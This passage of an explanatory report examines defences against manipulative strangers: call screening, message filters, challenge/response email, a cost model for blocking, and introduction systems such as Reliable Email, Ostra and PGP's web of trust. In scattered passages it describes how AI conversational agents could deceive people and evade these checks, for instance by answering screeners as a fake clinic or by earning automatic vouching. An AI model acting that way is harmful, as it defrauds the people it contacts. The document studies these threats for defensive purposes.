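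The risk of punishment depends on whether the sender's name leads to the culprit. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05 per cent of scammers. Scam profiles often use someone else's identity, and the person typing may be a trafficking victim. When a criminal takes over a work account, tracing the emails leads first to its innocent owner, though her employer can lock the account and warn everyone who received them. Tracing works best against established organisations, which have money and a reputation to lose, but a campaign that has broken no law faces no penalty.

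The XZ Utils case supports both sides of the argument. The attack took more than two years of work. Its discovery made the Jia Tan identity worthless and prompted developers to re-examine everything the account had contributed, but it did not reveal who was behind the name. Requiring proof of legal identity might have deterred the attacker, but it might also have deterred honest volunteers who prefer pseudonyms.

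AI cuts the labour needed to build up a record, but not the time it takes. Even so, one operator could use agents to maintain a thousand two-year records at once, and would need only a few of them to lead to a position of trust.

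## Can a contact list keep unknown persuaders out, and what does it cost?

Most people already have an allowlist in the contacts on their phone. It can stop a stranger from starting a conversation, which is how romance-baiting scams begin, but it doesn't help against a thief who writes from a friend's account. Phones, messaging apps and email services now let people silence or question anyone who isn't on the list, or set their messages aside.

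### Silencing and screening calls

Apple's *Manage unknown callers on iPhone* describes three settings for calls from unsaved numbers. On "Never", the phone rings as usual. On "Silence", the call goes silently to voicemail. On "Ask Reason for Calling", an automated voice asks the caller's reason before the phone rings, so the owner can decide whether to answer. A caller joins the owner's contact list when she saves his number.

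When an iPhone silences an unknown caller, he hears the owner's voicemail greeting and cannot tell whether she is avoiding strangers or just busy. His number still appears in her recent calls, according to MacRumors' *Check Out the Silence Unknown Callers Feature in iOS 13* (2019), so she can call him back.

Google's Pixel phones can also end a call without involving the owner. According to Google's *Screen your calls before you answer them*, an automated assistant answers, asks who is calling and why, and hangs up if it classes the call as spam. Otherwise the phone rings and displays the caller's answer. The owner can screen every unknown number or only suspicious ones, according to Android Authority, and can exempt a caller by saving their number. Screening starts automatically only in the United States, and owners in nine other countries have to tap a button for each call. Samsung's Galaxy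 phones offer call screening too, according to Knutsson's *Make unknown callers explain why they're calling* (2026).

Honest callers find call screening tiresome. In *A new app screens phone calls* (Daily Press, 2026), an advice column, a letter writer who phones clients for work describes waiting for the voicemail, giving a name, a reason or a number, and then waiting again while the software checks a list.

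Screening assumes, as MacRumors explains, that a doctor's office will say why it is calling and a robocaller will probably hang up. A recording can't answer an unexpected question, but a conversational agent can claim to be calling from the clinic about a test result. The phone's owner is then back to judging a message by its content, which the stranger chose.

### Folders for strangers' messages

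Apple's *View conversations from unknown senders in Messages on your iPhone* describes a similar filter for texts. It is off by default, except for people who had already turned on an older version. When it is on, messages from strangers go into a separate folder, and a badge shows that something new has arrived. The sender gets no notice that the message was filtered. Social apps such as Instagram have request folders that work in much the same way.

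The recipient can move a sender into her main list by tapping "Mark as Known", which also lets him reach her through other communication apps. The filter also stops applying to anyone she has replied to three times. Messages that the software classes as time-sensitive, such as verification codes and urgent requests, can still trigger a notification and stay in the main list for eight hours.

### Email that tests the stranger

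Some email services, such as HEY, hold the first message from any new address until the user approves or refuses the sender. A challenge/response system also holds a stranger's email, but it sends a reply asking him to confirm that he is a real correspondent and not a mailing robot. This gives him a chance to get through without waiting for the user. Brad Templeton, who wrote one of the earliest such systems in 1997, explains the idea in *Proper principles for Challenge/Response anti-spam systems*.

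Isacenkova and Balzarotti (2011), in *Measurement and Evaluation of a Real World Deployment*, studied a commercial version that protected 19,426 users in 47 companies. When a stranger wrote to a user, the system first ran the message through ordinary spam filters. If the message passed, the system held it and sent the stranger a link to a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle that is easier for people than for software. Once the stranger solved the puzzle, the system delivered the message and added the stranger's address to the user's list.

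A sender could also get onto the list without solving a puzzle if the user had written to him, added his address by hand, or picked his message out of a daily digest of held mail. The system deleted messages still held after 30 days.

### How a persuader gets onto the list

The easiest way for a stranger to get past a contact list is to get a reply. Someone who politely answers a scammer's wrong-number messages three times has taken him out of Apple's message filter without deciding to trust him. An older *iPhone User Guide* explains that links in a stranger's message will not open until the recipient replies or saves the sender. This safeguard gives a scammer a good reason to ask for a reply.

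Some lists also grow without their owner's knowledge. A 2023 post on Apple's support forum, *iOS 17.0.3 Silence Unknown Callers silences all callers not in contacts list*, quotes Apple's rule at the time, which let a call ring if the owner had texted the number before or if someone had shared it with her in an email. A persuader could have gotten a call through by first emailing her with his phone number in the signature. Apple's current instructions define unknown callers as numbers the owner has not saved.

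A caller can get past a contact list by forging a number on it. Apple advises people to save important numbers, such as a doctor's office. If a woman saves her bank's number and a fraudster forges it, her phone may ring and display the bank's name from her contacts. A contact list is therefore only as reliable as the authentication of senders, which is often poor for phone calls.

A fraudster can also get in by faking urgency. If he writes that a payment will fail tonight and the software classes his message as time-sensitive, it may get the same eight hours in the main list as a genuine alert.

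### Do these filters reduce contact or fraud?

The best evidence comes from the challenge-and-reply study, which concerns bulk spam. Over six months in 2010, the system sent about 4.3 million challenges. Mail servers accepted only 49 per cent of them, mostly because spammers had used addresses that did not exist. Recipients never opened 94 per cent of the links that arrived, and they solved about 4 per cent of the puzzles. The system blocked all automated spam from unknown addresses, except when someone whose address a spammer had forged solved the puzzle for a message she never wrote, which happened about once in every 10,000 challenges.

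But the system kept out only senders who would not take the trouble to solve a CAPTCHA. Senders of some bulk mailings, probably newsletters or marketing, solved as many as 97 per cent of them. Isacenkova and Balzarotti also point out that the method cannot stop a targeted attack, because the attacker can read the challenge and solve it. They considered this tolerable because, by one estimate, only one spam message in 5,000 was targeted. An operator with conversational agents can target everyone, and software can now solve many CAPTCHAs, so the 2010 results are a poor guide to how such a system would perform today.

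There is much less evidence for phones. Lovejoy (2026), in *Call Screening has made a big difference to my iPhone experience*, credits Apple's feature with protecting him from a growing number of spam calls, but he is one user. In an academic user study, *Fighting Voice Spam with a Virtual Assistant Prototype* (2020), participants called one another through a screening assistant, some reading from a script and others improvising. The study examined what the calls were like for participants but did not measure fraud.

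Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of whether silencing, call screening or message folders reduce fraud losses. A phone company could run one by turning a filter on for a random half of willing customers and comparing the two groups' later losses. For now, the case for these tools rests on the reasoning that scammers cannot persuade people they never reach. Google warns that its software cannot detect all spam calls.

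Silencing unknown callers may also add less protection than it seems to, because many people already ignore strangers. The engineer who blogs as Dr. Drang praised Apple's silencing feature in *I don't want nobody nobody sent* (2019), but he had almost never picked up unknown calls before he turned it on, so the gain for him was fewer interruptions. The feature adds the most safety for people who would otherwise answer.

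### How often people answer strangers

Surveys suggest that most people do not answer calls from unknown numbers. In YouGov's *Would you or would you not typically answer your phone* (2025), 28 per cent of 6,315 British adults said they typically would and 69 per cent said they would not. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* found that only 19 per cent of Americans generally answered, and that older and higher-income adults were among the less likely to do so. Pew's *The Challenges of Contact Tracing as U.S. Battles COVID-19* (2020) found that many people who let the phone ring did listen to their voicemail.

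The call-screening company Hiya reports a similar pattern in *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel*, which surveyed more than 12,000 people in six countries. When an unfamiliar number calls, 14 per cent answer at once, 28 per cent reject the call and 41 per cent wait to see whether the caller leaves a message. These surveys asked different questions in different countries, so they do not show a trend. People may also misreport their habits.

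Whether people answer also depends on the kind of number. The British regulator Ofcom (2022) asked people how likely they were to pick up, on a scale from one to five. The share choosing one of the two lowest points was 46 per cent for an unfamiliar British landline number, 57 per cent for a withheld number and 74 per cent for an unfamiliar international number. A relative calling from a hotel abroad is therefore less likely to get an answer than one calling from an unfamiliar British landline, even with no filter switched on.

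### Missed medical and public-health calls

Companies that sell calling or privacy products have publicised what people lose by not answering. In a survey of 1,000 Americans for the privacy company Cloaked, described by Information Security Buzz, two-thirds had missed an important call because they ignored an unknown number, and one in three had missed a call from a healthcare provider. *UK consumers screen calls amid contact centre trust gap* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of those who said they had ignored a legitimate call described a real consequence, such as a missed payment. Both companies benefit if people worry about missed calls, and neither survey measures how often an ignored call leads to such a loss.

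In the trial reported in *Effect of Text Messaging and Behavioral Interventions on COVID-19 Vaccination Uptake*, health service staff telephoned patients to offer a vaccine appointment. They could not reach 54.9 per cent of the 273 patients who were called without a text beforehand. In another group, they could not reach 47.8 per cent of the 178 patients who had replied "YES" or "CALL ME" to a text. These patients had just asked the clinic to call, so it is unlikely that they didn't want to hear from it.

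Missed calls have many other causes, though. *The changing face of missed appointments* lists poor signal, a busy line and work that keeps patients away from their phones, and notes that these are hard to tell from a deliberate choice not to answer. When a German clinic tried to recall 100 patients with untreated hepatitis C, 40 did not answer and 29 had apparently invalid numbers, according to *ReLink strategy in diagnosed-but-untreated hepatitis C-positive patients in Germany*. The clinic tried again by phone, email and letter, mostly without success. If wariness of unknown numbers were the main obstacle, letters should have worked better.

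COVID-19 contact tracers, who phoned infected people and those they had met, also failed to reach many of them, partly because calls went unanswered and partly because numbers were missing or wrong. Tracers could not reach a quarter of contacts in one North Carolina county and nearly half in another, and *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties* suggests reluctance to answer unknown numbers as one possible reason. In New Haven, only 17 per cent of the 1,160 infected people whom volunteers phoned neither answered nor called back, but the health department had no correct number for 31 per cent of all reported cases, according to *Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency*. One American study in the review *Contact tracing strategies for infectious diseases* recorded why interviews with contacts failed: 14 per cent did not respond to calls, 11 per cent had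 no available number and 5 per cent refused.

None of these studies recorded who had silenced unknown callers, so they measure how often legitimate health calls fail but not how many of those failures a filter caused. The failure rates are a rough upper limit on the damage from filtering, and they are high enough to matter.

Call blocking and screening make some exceptions for emergencies. American phone companies that block calls must make all reasonable efforts not to block those from emergency call centres, under rules the FCC summarised in May 2026. On an iPhone, calling the emergency services turns screening off for 24 hours so that a dispatcher can ring back. But if someone else called the ambulance for her son, a mother's phone could still screen a call from the hospital.

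### Surveys and political texts

Pollsters also need strangers to answer. Response to telephone surveys had been falling for decades before phones could screen calls automatically, so the new filters cannot have started the decline, though they may add to it. *Recruitment using mobile telephones in an Irish general population sexual health survey* reports that in a 2010 survey dialled from a hidden number, 30 per cent of valid mobile numbers and 24 per cent of valid landlines had still not answered after ten attempts. *An Examination of Responses to COVID-19 Contact-Tracing Efforts* reports that a later attempt to survey 11,718 patients in Los Angeles got responses from 12 per cent. If the people who ignore strangers hold different views from those who answer, low response will skew a survey's results as well as make it expensive.

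Political campaigns depend heavily on texting people who have never saved the campaign's number. In 2025, before Apple's new message filter reached most iPhones, Republican fundraisers objected that it would hide their texts from supporters and cost them donations. The filter sorts texts by whether the recipient knows the sender, so it treats a campaign's texts much like a shop's. But a supporter who gave a campaign her number at a rally may never have saved the campaign's number, and its texts will then look like a stranger's. The fundraisers were predicting losses, and it remains unclear how much money the filter has cost them.

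Recipients have reason to want such a filter, since Americans received about 19 billion automated texts in 2024, up from 7 billion in 2021, according to figures from the consumer group PIRG reported by CBS News. Apple also lets users in the United States, Brazil and India choose which kinds of messages from strangers trigger notifications, including personal messages and promotions, so someone who wants to hear from some strangers doesn't have to silence them all.

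### Authenticated email that servers reject

Email from a friend on the recipient's contact list can be lost before the list is applied. In *The Fragility of DNS-Based Security Under Imperfect DNS Operation*, a February 2026 workshop paper, Hager and Petrlic explained why receivers sometimes reject correctly authenticated email. Over four months they sent 109,649 identical, properly signed emails from six domains to accounts at Microsoft and Google.

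Longer DKIM keys are more secure but make the DNS reply that carries them bigger, and replies over 512 bytes need either an extension to the original protocol or a slower type of connection. Hager and Petrlic found that a Microsoft DNS server involved in delivering mail did not support the extension. The share of DKIM checks that failed depended on the length of the key and on the company that hosted the sender's DNS records:

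| Length of the DKIM key | DNS records at Amazon | DNS records at Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 0% | 0% |
| 2048 bits (the usual standard today) | 8–9% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4096 bits | 11–13% | 11–13% |

All the failures occurred at Microsoft, not Google. A failure doesn't necessarily mean a lost email, because the message can still pass DMARC through SPF. But SPF can fail for a similar reason. When the researchers added extra text records to one domain, as companies do when they sign up for online services, its SPF errors doubled. Adobe's domain had 69 such records, 67 of which were there to prove to other services that Adobe owned the domain.

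A sender can therefore lose mail by following good security advice. A shorter key would avoid the problem but make her signature easier to forge. The better remedy is for Microsoft to move customers to a newer delivery domain that supports the extension.

Challenge-and-reply systems lose mail in a way that is harder to count. Of the email that reached inboxes at the 47 companies, 94 per cent came from senders already on the list and arrived at once. Half of the rest waited less than 30 minutes, and only about 0.6 per cent of the total was more than a day late. Senders released about 151,000 messages by solving the puzzle, and users released another 56,000 from the digest, so more than a quarter of the released messages came from people or automated services that had not completed the challenge. If a user overlooked such a message in the digest, it disappeared after 30 days and is not included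 in these figures.

### When blocking pays

A person deciding whether to block strangers has to weigh a small chance of a large loss against the value of the honest contacts she would miss. Let h be the share of unknown contacts that are hostile, p the chance that a hostile one persuades her, L her loss if it does, and V the average value to her of a legitimate contact. Blocking pays when:

h × p × L > (1 − h) × V

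A user should block unknown contacts if the expected loss from accepting one more exceeds the expected benefit. Suppose one unknown contact in five is hostile, one hostile contact in 200 succeeds, and a success costs her $5,000. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.005 × $5,000, or $5. If an honest stranger's call is worth V to her on average, the expected benefit is 0.8 × V, so she breaks even when V is $6.25 and should block if V is lower.

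These numbers are only an illustration, but changing them one at a time shows what matters:

| Change from the first example | Break-even value of a legitimate contact |
|---|---|
| No change | $6.25 |
| Persuasion becomes three times as effective (p = 0.015) | $18.75 |
| Hostile contacts quadruple while honest ones stay the same (h = 0.5) | $25.00 |
| She could lose $100,000 in savings | $125.00 |
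| Her bank limits any loss to $500 | $0.63 |

Conversational agents could plausibly raise both p and h, and the two effects multiply. If persuasion becomes three times as effective and hostile contacts quadruple, the break-even value rises twelvefold, to $75, and many people who now answer would be better off not answering.

If she judges V by last week's calls, however, she will tend to underestimate it and block strangers too readily. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 honest calls from strangers are worth $1 to her, but one is from a hospital and worth $10,000. The average is about $11, so at a break-even of $6.25 she should keep answering, even though nearly every call she takes will seem a waste of time.

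Voicemail makes blocking cheaper. Suppose half of the honest callers leave a message that she acts on in time, and she ignores messages from hostile callers. Blocking then costs her only half the value of the honest calls, and the break-even in the first example doubles to $12.50.

Call screening is a compromise between blocking and answering. If a screener stops 80 per cent of hostile callers and puts off 10 per cent of honest ones, then with the other numbers from the first example, and no voicemail, screening is the best choice for anyone who values an honest call at between $1.39 and $50. If agents learn to answer the screener's questions and it stops only 20 per cent of hostile callers, the range narrows to between $5.56 and $12.50. In both cases, blocking is best for people who value an honest call at less than the range, and answering is best for those who value it at more.

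The model suits fraud better than politics, because a fraud victim can count what she lost, while a voter may not consider it a loss when a stranger talks him into a new opinion.

### People who depend on strangers

For a retired woman with large savings and few reasons to hear from strangers, L is high and V is low, so a contact-only phone makes sense. A shopkeeper may have the same savings and face the same scammers, but some of her unknown callers are new customers. If one honest caller in four brings her $40 in profit, V is $10. With the other numbers from the first example, she should answer unknown calls, but if persuasion becomes three times as effective, she should block them.

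In practice she can't block new customers and stay in business. She can instead reduce L, her possible loss, for example by calling back before she pays any new account. If that cuts L from $5,000 to $500, the break-even falls to $1.88 even with the more persuasive scammers, and she can keep answering. One business owner complained on Apple's support forum, in *Silence unknown callers*, that most of his important calls came from unknown numbers and that he had never wanted the phone to silence them.

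A journalist faces a more extreme version of the hospital problem. Most tips from strangers may be worthless, but one could lead to a major story, and its source may be too frightened to give a name to an automated assistant. For a doctor, much of V belongs to someone else, such as a patient calling from a borrowed phone. Both can publish one number or address for strangers, which a colleague or a cautious routine handles, and keep another for people they know. A large clinic can afford this more easily than a freelance reporter.

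A recipient also has little reason to consider how her choice harms other people. When she ignores a contact tracer, some of the harm falls on the people she later infects. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* found that two in three people with COVID-19 either could not be reached for an interview or named no contacts, and that tracers reached an average of 0.7 contacts by phone per case. Even if each person sets her filter sensibly for herself, people may collectively block more than is good for them. Accepting friends of friends, or letting strangers pay or prove something to get through, might recover some of the lost contact.

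## Can an introduction from a friend let in the right strangers?

A contact list can't distinguish a friend's architect from a swindler if the recipient has saved neither address. Most people would ask the friend about the sender. In the 2000s, two groups of computer scientists tried to build that habit into messaging software. Reliable Email delivers a stranger's message if someone the recipient trusts has vouched for the sender. Ostra lets strangers write to each other through chains of acquaintances and limits how many unwanted messages each chain can carry. Both groups were trying to stop bulk spam, not conversational agents.

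### How Reliable Email finds a shared friend

*Re* (Garriss, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) describes how the system works. Suppose an architect writes for the first time to a woman whose brother once hired him, and she has already vouched for her brother.

1. Some time earlier, the brother's email software signed a short statement that he trusts the architect not to send spam. The statement has an expiry date, and a server at the architect's email domain keeps a copy.
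2. When the architect writes to the woman, his software attaches a signed token that names him, her and the message. Her software asks his server to confirm that the token is genuine and unused, so nobody else can write in his name.
3. Her software checks whether she has vouched for the architect herself. If she has, the message goes straight to her inbox.
4. If she hasn't, her software asks his server whether anyone she has vouched for has vouched for him. The server returns her brother's statement.
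5. Her software checks the brother's signature and the expiry date, then delivers the message.

If the sender and recipient have no friend in common, the message goes through the recipient's ordinary spam filter. Reliable Email therefore only exempts some senders from the filter and never blocks anyone. The researchers limited the chain between sender and recipient to one friend because longer chains would admit more strangers on weaker evidence.

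### Comparing address books without revealing them

For the fourth step, Reliable Email uses private matching, which lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. It would be simpler for the woman to send the architect's server a list of her contacts, but few people would want to do that.

The woman's software turns the address of each person she has vouched for into a number, then builds a formula that equals zero only for those numbers. If her contacts are 3 and 7, the formula is:

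P(y) = (3 − y) × (7 − y)

Her software encrypts the formula and sends it to the architect's server, which can calculate with it but cannot read it. For each person who has vouched for the architect, the server puts that person's number in place of y and works out:

answer = r × P(y) + signed statement

Here r is a new random number each time. Suppose contacts 5 and 7 have vouched for the architect. For contact 7, P(y) is zero, so the answer is the signed statement, which the woman's software can decrypt and read. For contact 5, P(y) is −4, and the random multiple of it makes the statement unreadable. She learns that she and the architect both know contact 7, but not that he knows contact 5. The exchange reveals nothing to his server about her contacts except the maximum number she could have.

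The original method took the sender's server almost 40 seconds when each side had 160 contacts. Freedman and Nicolosi's *Efficient Private Techniques for Verifying Social Proximity* later presented a faster one. With 1,000 contacts on each side, it cut the sender's work from over 41 minutes to about 15 milliseconds.

They also fixed a privacy flaw. A recipient could add anyone to her own list, such as a business rival, and find out whether the rival had vouched for the person writing to her. In the newer version, she can discover only the statements of people who have given her permission. Heinrich, Hollick and colleagues (2021) later proposed private matching for Apple's file-sharing service AirDrop in *PrivateDrop*, after finding that attackers could learn users' phone numbers and email addresses.

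### How much mail the introductions would admit

Garriss and colleagues had no large group of users, so they tested the idea on records of real email from a corporation and New York University. They left out messages the existing filters had flagged as spam.

| | Corporation | University |
|---|---|---|
| Email users | More than 80,000 | About 60,000 |
| Period covered | About a month | About a week |
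| Share of all mail accepted | Almost 75% | Over 60% |
| Part of that share due to friends of friends | About 10 points | About 7 points |
| Share of strangers' mail accepted through friends of friends | 26% | 13% |

The researchers assumed that everyone vouched for everyone they exchanged email with, and that all the corporation's employees vouched for one another. Real people would probably be choosier. Even with these assumptions, about three-quarters of the strangers' mail at the corporation, and more at the university, came from people with no shared friend to vouch for them.

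The paper's best-known result is that Reliable Email could prevent up to 88 per cent of the false rejections made by the corporation's spam filter. That figure comes from 172 messages, most of them reported by outsiders whose email had bounced. About 84 per cent came from senders the recipient would already have vouched for directly. Friends of friends added only 5 per cent, or about nine messages. An authenticated contact list that updated itself would have let through nearly all the other messages that Reliable Email could have saved.

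The records also could not show how many manipulators would get in. They are evidence only that introductions admit some legitimate mail.

### How Ostra charges for unwanted messages

*Ostra* (Mislove, Post and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that puts a credit limit on every relationship and deducts credit for messages that recipients don't want.

Suppose Ana knows Ben and Ben knows Carla, but Ana and Carla have never met. Each relationship has a limit of three credits. When Ana writes to Carla, Ostra finds the chain through Ben and reserves one credit on each of its two links. If Carla marks the message as wanted, Ostra releases the credits and nobody owes anything. If she marks it as unwanted, Ana owes Ben one credit and Ben owes Carla one. Ben is no worse off, because Ana owes him as much as he owes Carla.

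After three unwanted messages, Ana owes Ben three credits and can't send anything more through him. Debts shrink by 10 per cent a day, so hers takes four days to fall below two credits, which leaves room for another message. Ben also owes Carla three credits, so his own messages can't use that link either, unless Carla forgives some of the debt or has put him on a list of people whose messages she always accepts. If she has done neither, Ostra has to find another chain between them.

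The paper gives a limit on how many unwanted messages one person can send in the long run:

unwanted messages per day ≤ d × L × D + S

Here d is the share of a debt that Ostra cancels each day, L is the credit limit on each link, and D is the number of links the sender has. S is the number of messages the sender receives and marks as unwanted each day, each of which earns a credit. With a daily cancellation of 10 per cent, a credit limit of three, 20 links and no incoming unwanted mail, the result is 0.1 × 3 × 20, or six a day. The sender could also run up 60 credits of debt at the start. Inventing extra identities does not raise the sender's overall limit, because their messages must still leave through a link to a real person.

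### Simulated spammers and honest senders

Mislove and colleagues simulated Ostra on a network of 446,181 YouTube users. When about 1 per cent of them were spammers trying to send 500 messages each, everyone else received an average of 0.22 unwanted messages a week. The test may have been too difficult for Ostra, because some YouTube users had thousands of links that had taken them no effort to make.

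To estimate delays for honest senders, the researchers used 100 days of email from their own institutes. If recipients took an average of two hours to judge a message, 0.38 per cent of outgoing messages had to wait for the sender's credit, with an average delay of 2.2 hours. If recipients took an average of six hours, 0.57 per cent had to wait, with an average delay of 6.1 hours.

The results were worse for incoming mail. About 1.3 per cent of it was late, by an average of 4.1 hours if recipients were quick and 16.6 hours if they were slow. Three people with a lot of mail received over 98 per cent of the late messages. A journalist who depends on tips from strangers could have the same problem, though the researchers expect such people to check their mail often.

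Sirivianos, Yang and Kim (2009), in *SocialFilter*, found a more serious problem when they simulated Ostra on a network of 50,000 Facebook users. It blocked about 94 per cent of spam, but when 1 per cent of users were spammers, about 0.6 per cent of honest email could not be sent, because spammers had used up the credit on the links it needed, as Ana did on Ben's link to Carla. That share rose when spammers also marked honest messages as unwanted. Sirivianos and colleagues were promoting a competing system, but the weakness follows from Ostra's design.

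### An agent that nobody reports

Ostra charges a sender only when the recipient objects. If she gives no verdict within a few days, the message counts as wanted. A sender's reach therefore depends on how many people object:

strangers reached per day = unwanted messages allowed per day ÷ share of recipients who object

With an allowance of six, a spammer whom 90 per cent of recipients report can write to about seven people a day. A conversational agent whom only 2 per cent report could write to 300, but only if recipients judged its messages quickly, because a sender with 20 links can have only 60 messages awaiting judgment at once. Mislove and colleagues suggest treating a reply as a sign that a message was wanted, which would release the credit immediately. An agent that drew more replies would then get through its list of targets faster.

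The charge is also one credit regardless of harm, whether the message is merely an irritating advertisement or leads someone to lose her savings. Victims of romance-baiting scams may take weeks or months to realise they have been deceived, and by then Ostra has counted the earlier messages as wanted. Ostra would do more against the wrong-number messages that start such scams, if recipients bother to object.

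Honest senders can lose credit too. A recipient may mark a journalist's awkward question or a neighbour's accurate warning as unwanted.

A different weakness of Reliable Email is that an agent may win over the friend first. Garriss and colleagues suggest that software could automatically vouch for anyone the user writes to, or anyone who sends her three emails that she doesn't discard and that aren't spam. An agent could easily send three such emails, and it would then have an introduction to everyone who had vouched for her. If an agent gets 50 people to vouch for it, and 100 others have vouched for each of them, it can reach up to 5,000 inboxes as a friend of a friend.

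As designed, Reliable Email would only let these messages skip a spam filter they might have passed anyway. The introduction matters more if the recipient blocks every stranger who lacks one, or trusts a message more because of it.

An experiment on Facebook suggests that a shared contact makes people less wary. The Register (2011) reports that researchers had automated accounts send friend requests to strangers, and about 19 per cent accepted. The accounts then sent requests to the friends of those people, and 59 per cent (2,079 of 3,517) accepted. Some of the difference may exist because people who accept strangers have friends who do the same. The shared friends had only accepted the accounts' requests, without recommending the accounts to anyone. An agent's circle of friends would not necessarily look suspicious, since *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026) describes AI-run accounts whose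 connections closely resemble a human network.

### What makes an introduction informative

An introduction, like an A grade on a phone call, is useful evidence only if honest strangers are more likely to get one than dishonest ones. Suppose a careful friend would introduce 30 per cent of the honest strangers she meets and 1 per cent of the dishonest ones. Her introduction would multiply the odds that a stranger is honest by 30. If her software instead vouched for anyone who sent three polite emails, perhaps 90 per cent of honest strangers and 80 per cent of manipulative agents would qualify, and the odds would rise by only an eighth.

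A careful friend does better partly because she knows things the stranger could not easily fake. The brother has seen whether the architect's roof leaks, while someone who has only exchanged emails with an agent knows only what the agent chose to write. The friend's knowledge also has to be relevant. In Reliable Email, vouching for someone means trusting him not to send spam, which is no reason to trust his investment advice.

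People also take more care when a bad introduction could embarrass them. Reliable Email shows the recipient which friend vouched for the sender, so she can ignore that friend's introductions in future. Freedman and Nicolosi considered hiding the friend's name for greater privacy, but argued that the recipient needs it to correct mistakes. In Ostra, the people in the middle have much less at stake. The system uses Ben's relationships without asking him whether Ana should write to Carla, and he neither gains nor loses credit overall, whatever Carla thinks of the message.

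*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) proposes RepuLink, a system that would give people like Ben more reason to be careful. When someone behaves badly, it lowers the reputation of those who endorsed him, and of those who endorsed them. It also passes rewards back for good behaviour. The penalties still depend on someone noticing the harm. If the penalties are severe, people may refuse to vouch for anyone they haven't known for years, which would hurt honest newcomers.

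Introductions also carry more information when each person can give only a few. Someone who can give ten a year will probably save them for people she knows well, whereas without a limit she could vouch for everyone who asks. Reliable Email doesn't limit introductions. Ostra limits unwanted messages, which restrains spammers but doesn't make anyone choose whom to recommend. A strict quota on introductions would again be hardest on newcomers, who have few friends to ask.

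Even an introduction that meets all these conditions can be wrong if the friend has been deceived. A woman who believes in her online boyfriend might sincerely recommend him to her sister, even though she risks their relationship by doing so. The maintainer of XZ Utils made the same kind of mistake about Jia Tan. A friend's introduction is therefore most useful against an agent when the friend is relying on more than the agent's messages, such as having met the person or knowing his family.

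### Why neither system caught on, and what has replaced them

Neither system appears to have come into wide use. The research survey *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (Zhong and Sastry, 2017) discusses both as examples, along with successors such as LENS, which lets chosen "gatekeepers" vouch for senders outside a recipient's circle.

The designs suggest some reasons. Reliable Email works only if the sender's and recipient's domains both run the special server, so the first domains to install it would have gained little. Even with everyone taking part, friends of friends added only about 7 to 10 percentage points to the share of mail accepted. Ostra needs a network that people join by invitation, recipients who judge the messages they receive, and a central operator that can see who knows whom. Ordinary email has no such operator, and the version Mislove and colleagues sketched without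 one would have required every user to run extra software.

Interest in introductions has revived in open-source software, where volunteers now receive large numbers of worthless contributions written with AI. *Vouch* (Willison, 2026) describes a tool by the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto that stops people from contributing to a project until an existing contributor vouches for them. Contributors can also "denounce" people to block them. Each project decides what a person must do to be vouched for. According to the tool's description on Ecosyste.ms, it is experimental and the Ghostty project uses it.

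Projects can also choose to accept one another's lists, much as Reliable Email accepts friends of friends. An honest programmer then doesn't have to prove himself to each project. But an agent that fools one project can also get into the others, whose members may know nothing about it beyond its name on a list.

*GLP* (2026), which presents a programming language for building social networks and other services, describes a more deliberate kind of introduction. A mutual friend sends each of two people one end of a private channel, which connects them only if both accept. The friend has to decide that these two people should meet, whereas Reliable Email's automatic matching requires no such decision.

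The Linux Foundation, which supports the Linux operating system, is also backing digital credentials that record who knows whom. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* presents them as a more private replacement for the web of trust among developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the system. In October 2026, Reed, Gore and Montgomery proposed in *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* that the kernel project adopt such a system, citing the XZ Utils attack as one reason.

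In a one-day trial at a conference earlier in the year, 200 people used an app to exchange these credentials and made more than 650 connections with one another, or about six or seven each. Such a credential could be good evidence that its holder is a real person whom somebody has met, but it is much weaker evidence that the holder is honest if the two only chatted over coffee.

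## Can a web of trust tell real people from invented ones?

In a web of trust, a recipient can be introduced to people her friends don't know, through a chain in which each person vouches for the next. The chain can include people she has never met, and each extra link is another chance for someone to vouch for an invented person. Early webs of trust left users to judge these chains themselves, while later ones use algorithms that limit how many false identities can get in.

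### What a PGP signature vouches for

The best-known web of trust belongs to PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program for encrypting and signing email that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. As with DKIM, each user keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. Suppose a woman wants to write confidentially to a lawyer she has never met. She finds a public key online under his name, but an impostor could have posted it and would then be able to read whatever she encrypts with it. She can be more confident that the key is the lawyer's if her brother, whose key she already has, knows the lawyer and has signed it.

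Her brother's signature means that the lawyer's key belongs to the person her brother knows by that name. It does not mean that the lawyer is honest. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020) points out that it also does not establish that the name is his legal one or that he has no other. The lawyer could attend several gatherings where PGP users sign one another's keys, give a different name at each, and collect genuine signatures from different people.

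Ford, a computer scientist, argues that social trust solves the wrong problem for anyone trying to detect false identities. People can vouch for what they have seen, such as a friend's skill at the piano, but they can't observe that someone has no second identity. Similarly, the friend's colleagues can't conclude that she doesn't play just because the office has no piano. Ford also objects to asking people to vouch that their friends have no second identity. People often have good reasons to keep parts of their lives separate, and friends who had to vouch that none of them was hiding anything would end up watching one another.

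Ford was writing about online voting, where each person should have exactly one vote. His objection matters less to someone deciding whether to answer a single message from a lawyer, since a lawyer who uses a second name may still be a good lawyer. If her brother has met the lawyer, he can also vouch that the lawyer exists. The objection matters more when she counts endorsements, because ten of them may come from one person.

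PGP's web of trust never spread far. Ford describes its use as rare even among privacy activists. Precise numbers would be hard to get because, as Zhong and Sastry note, nobody holds a complete record of such a web.

### The 2019 attack on PGP's key servers

PGP users find one another's keys, and the signatures on them, through public key servers. In late June 2019 unknown attackers added hundreds of thousands of signatures to the keys of two well-known developers, Robert J. Hansen and Daniel Kahn Gillmor, and uploaded the results. Neal (2019) reports that anyone who downloaded either key then received tens of megabytes of data instead of tens of kilobytes. Hansen warned that importing one of these keys would very likely break a user's software in ways that were hard to diagnose.

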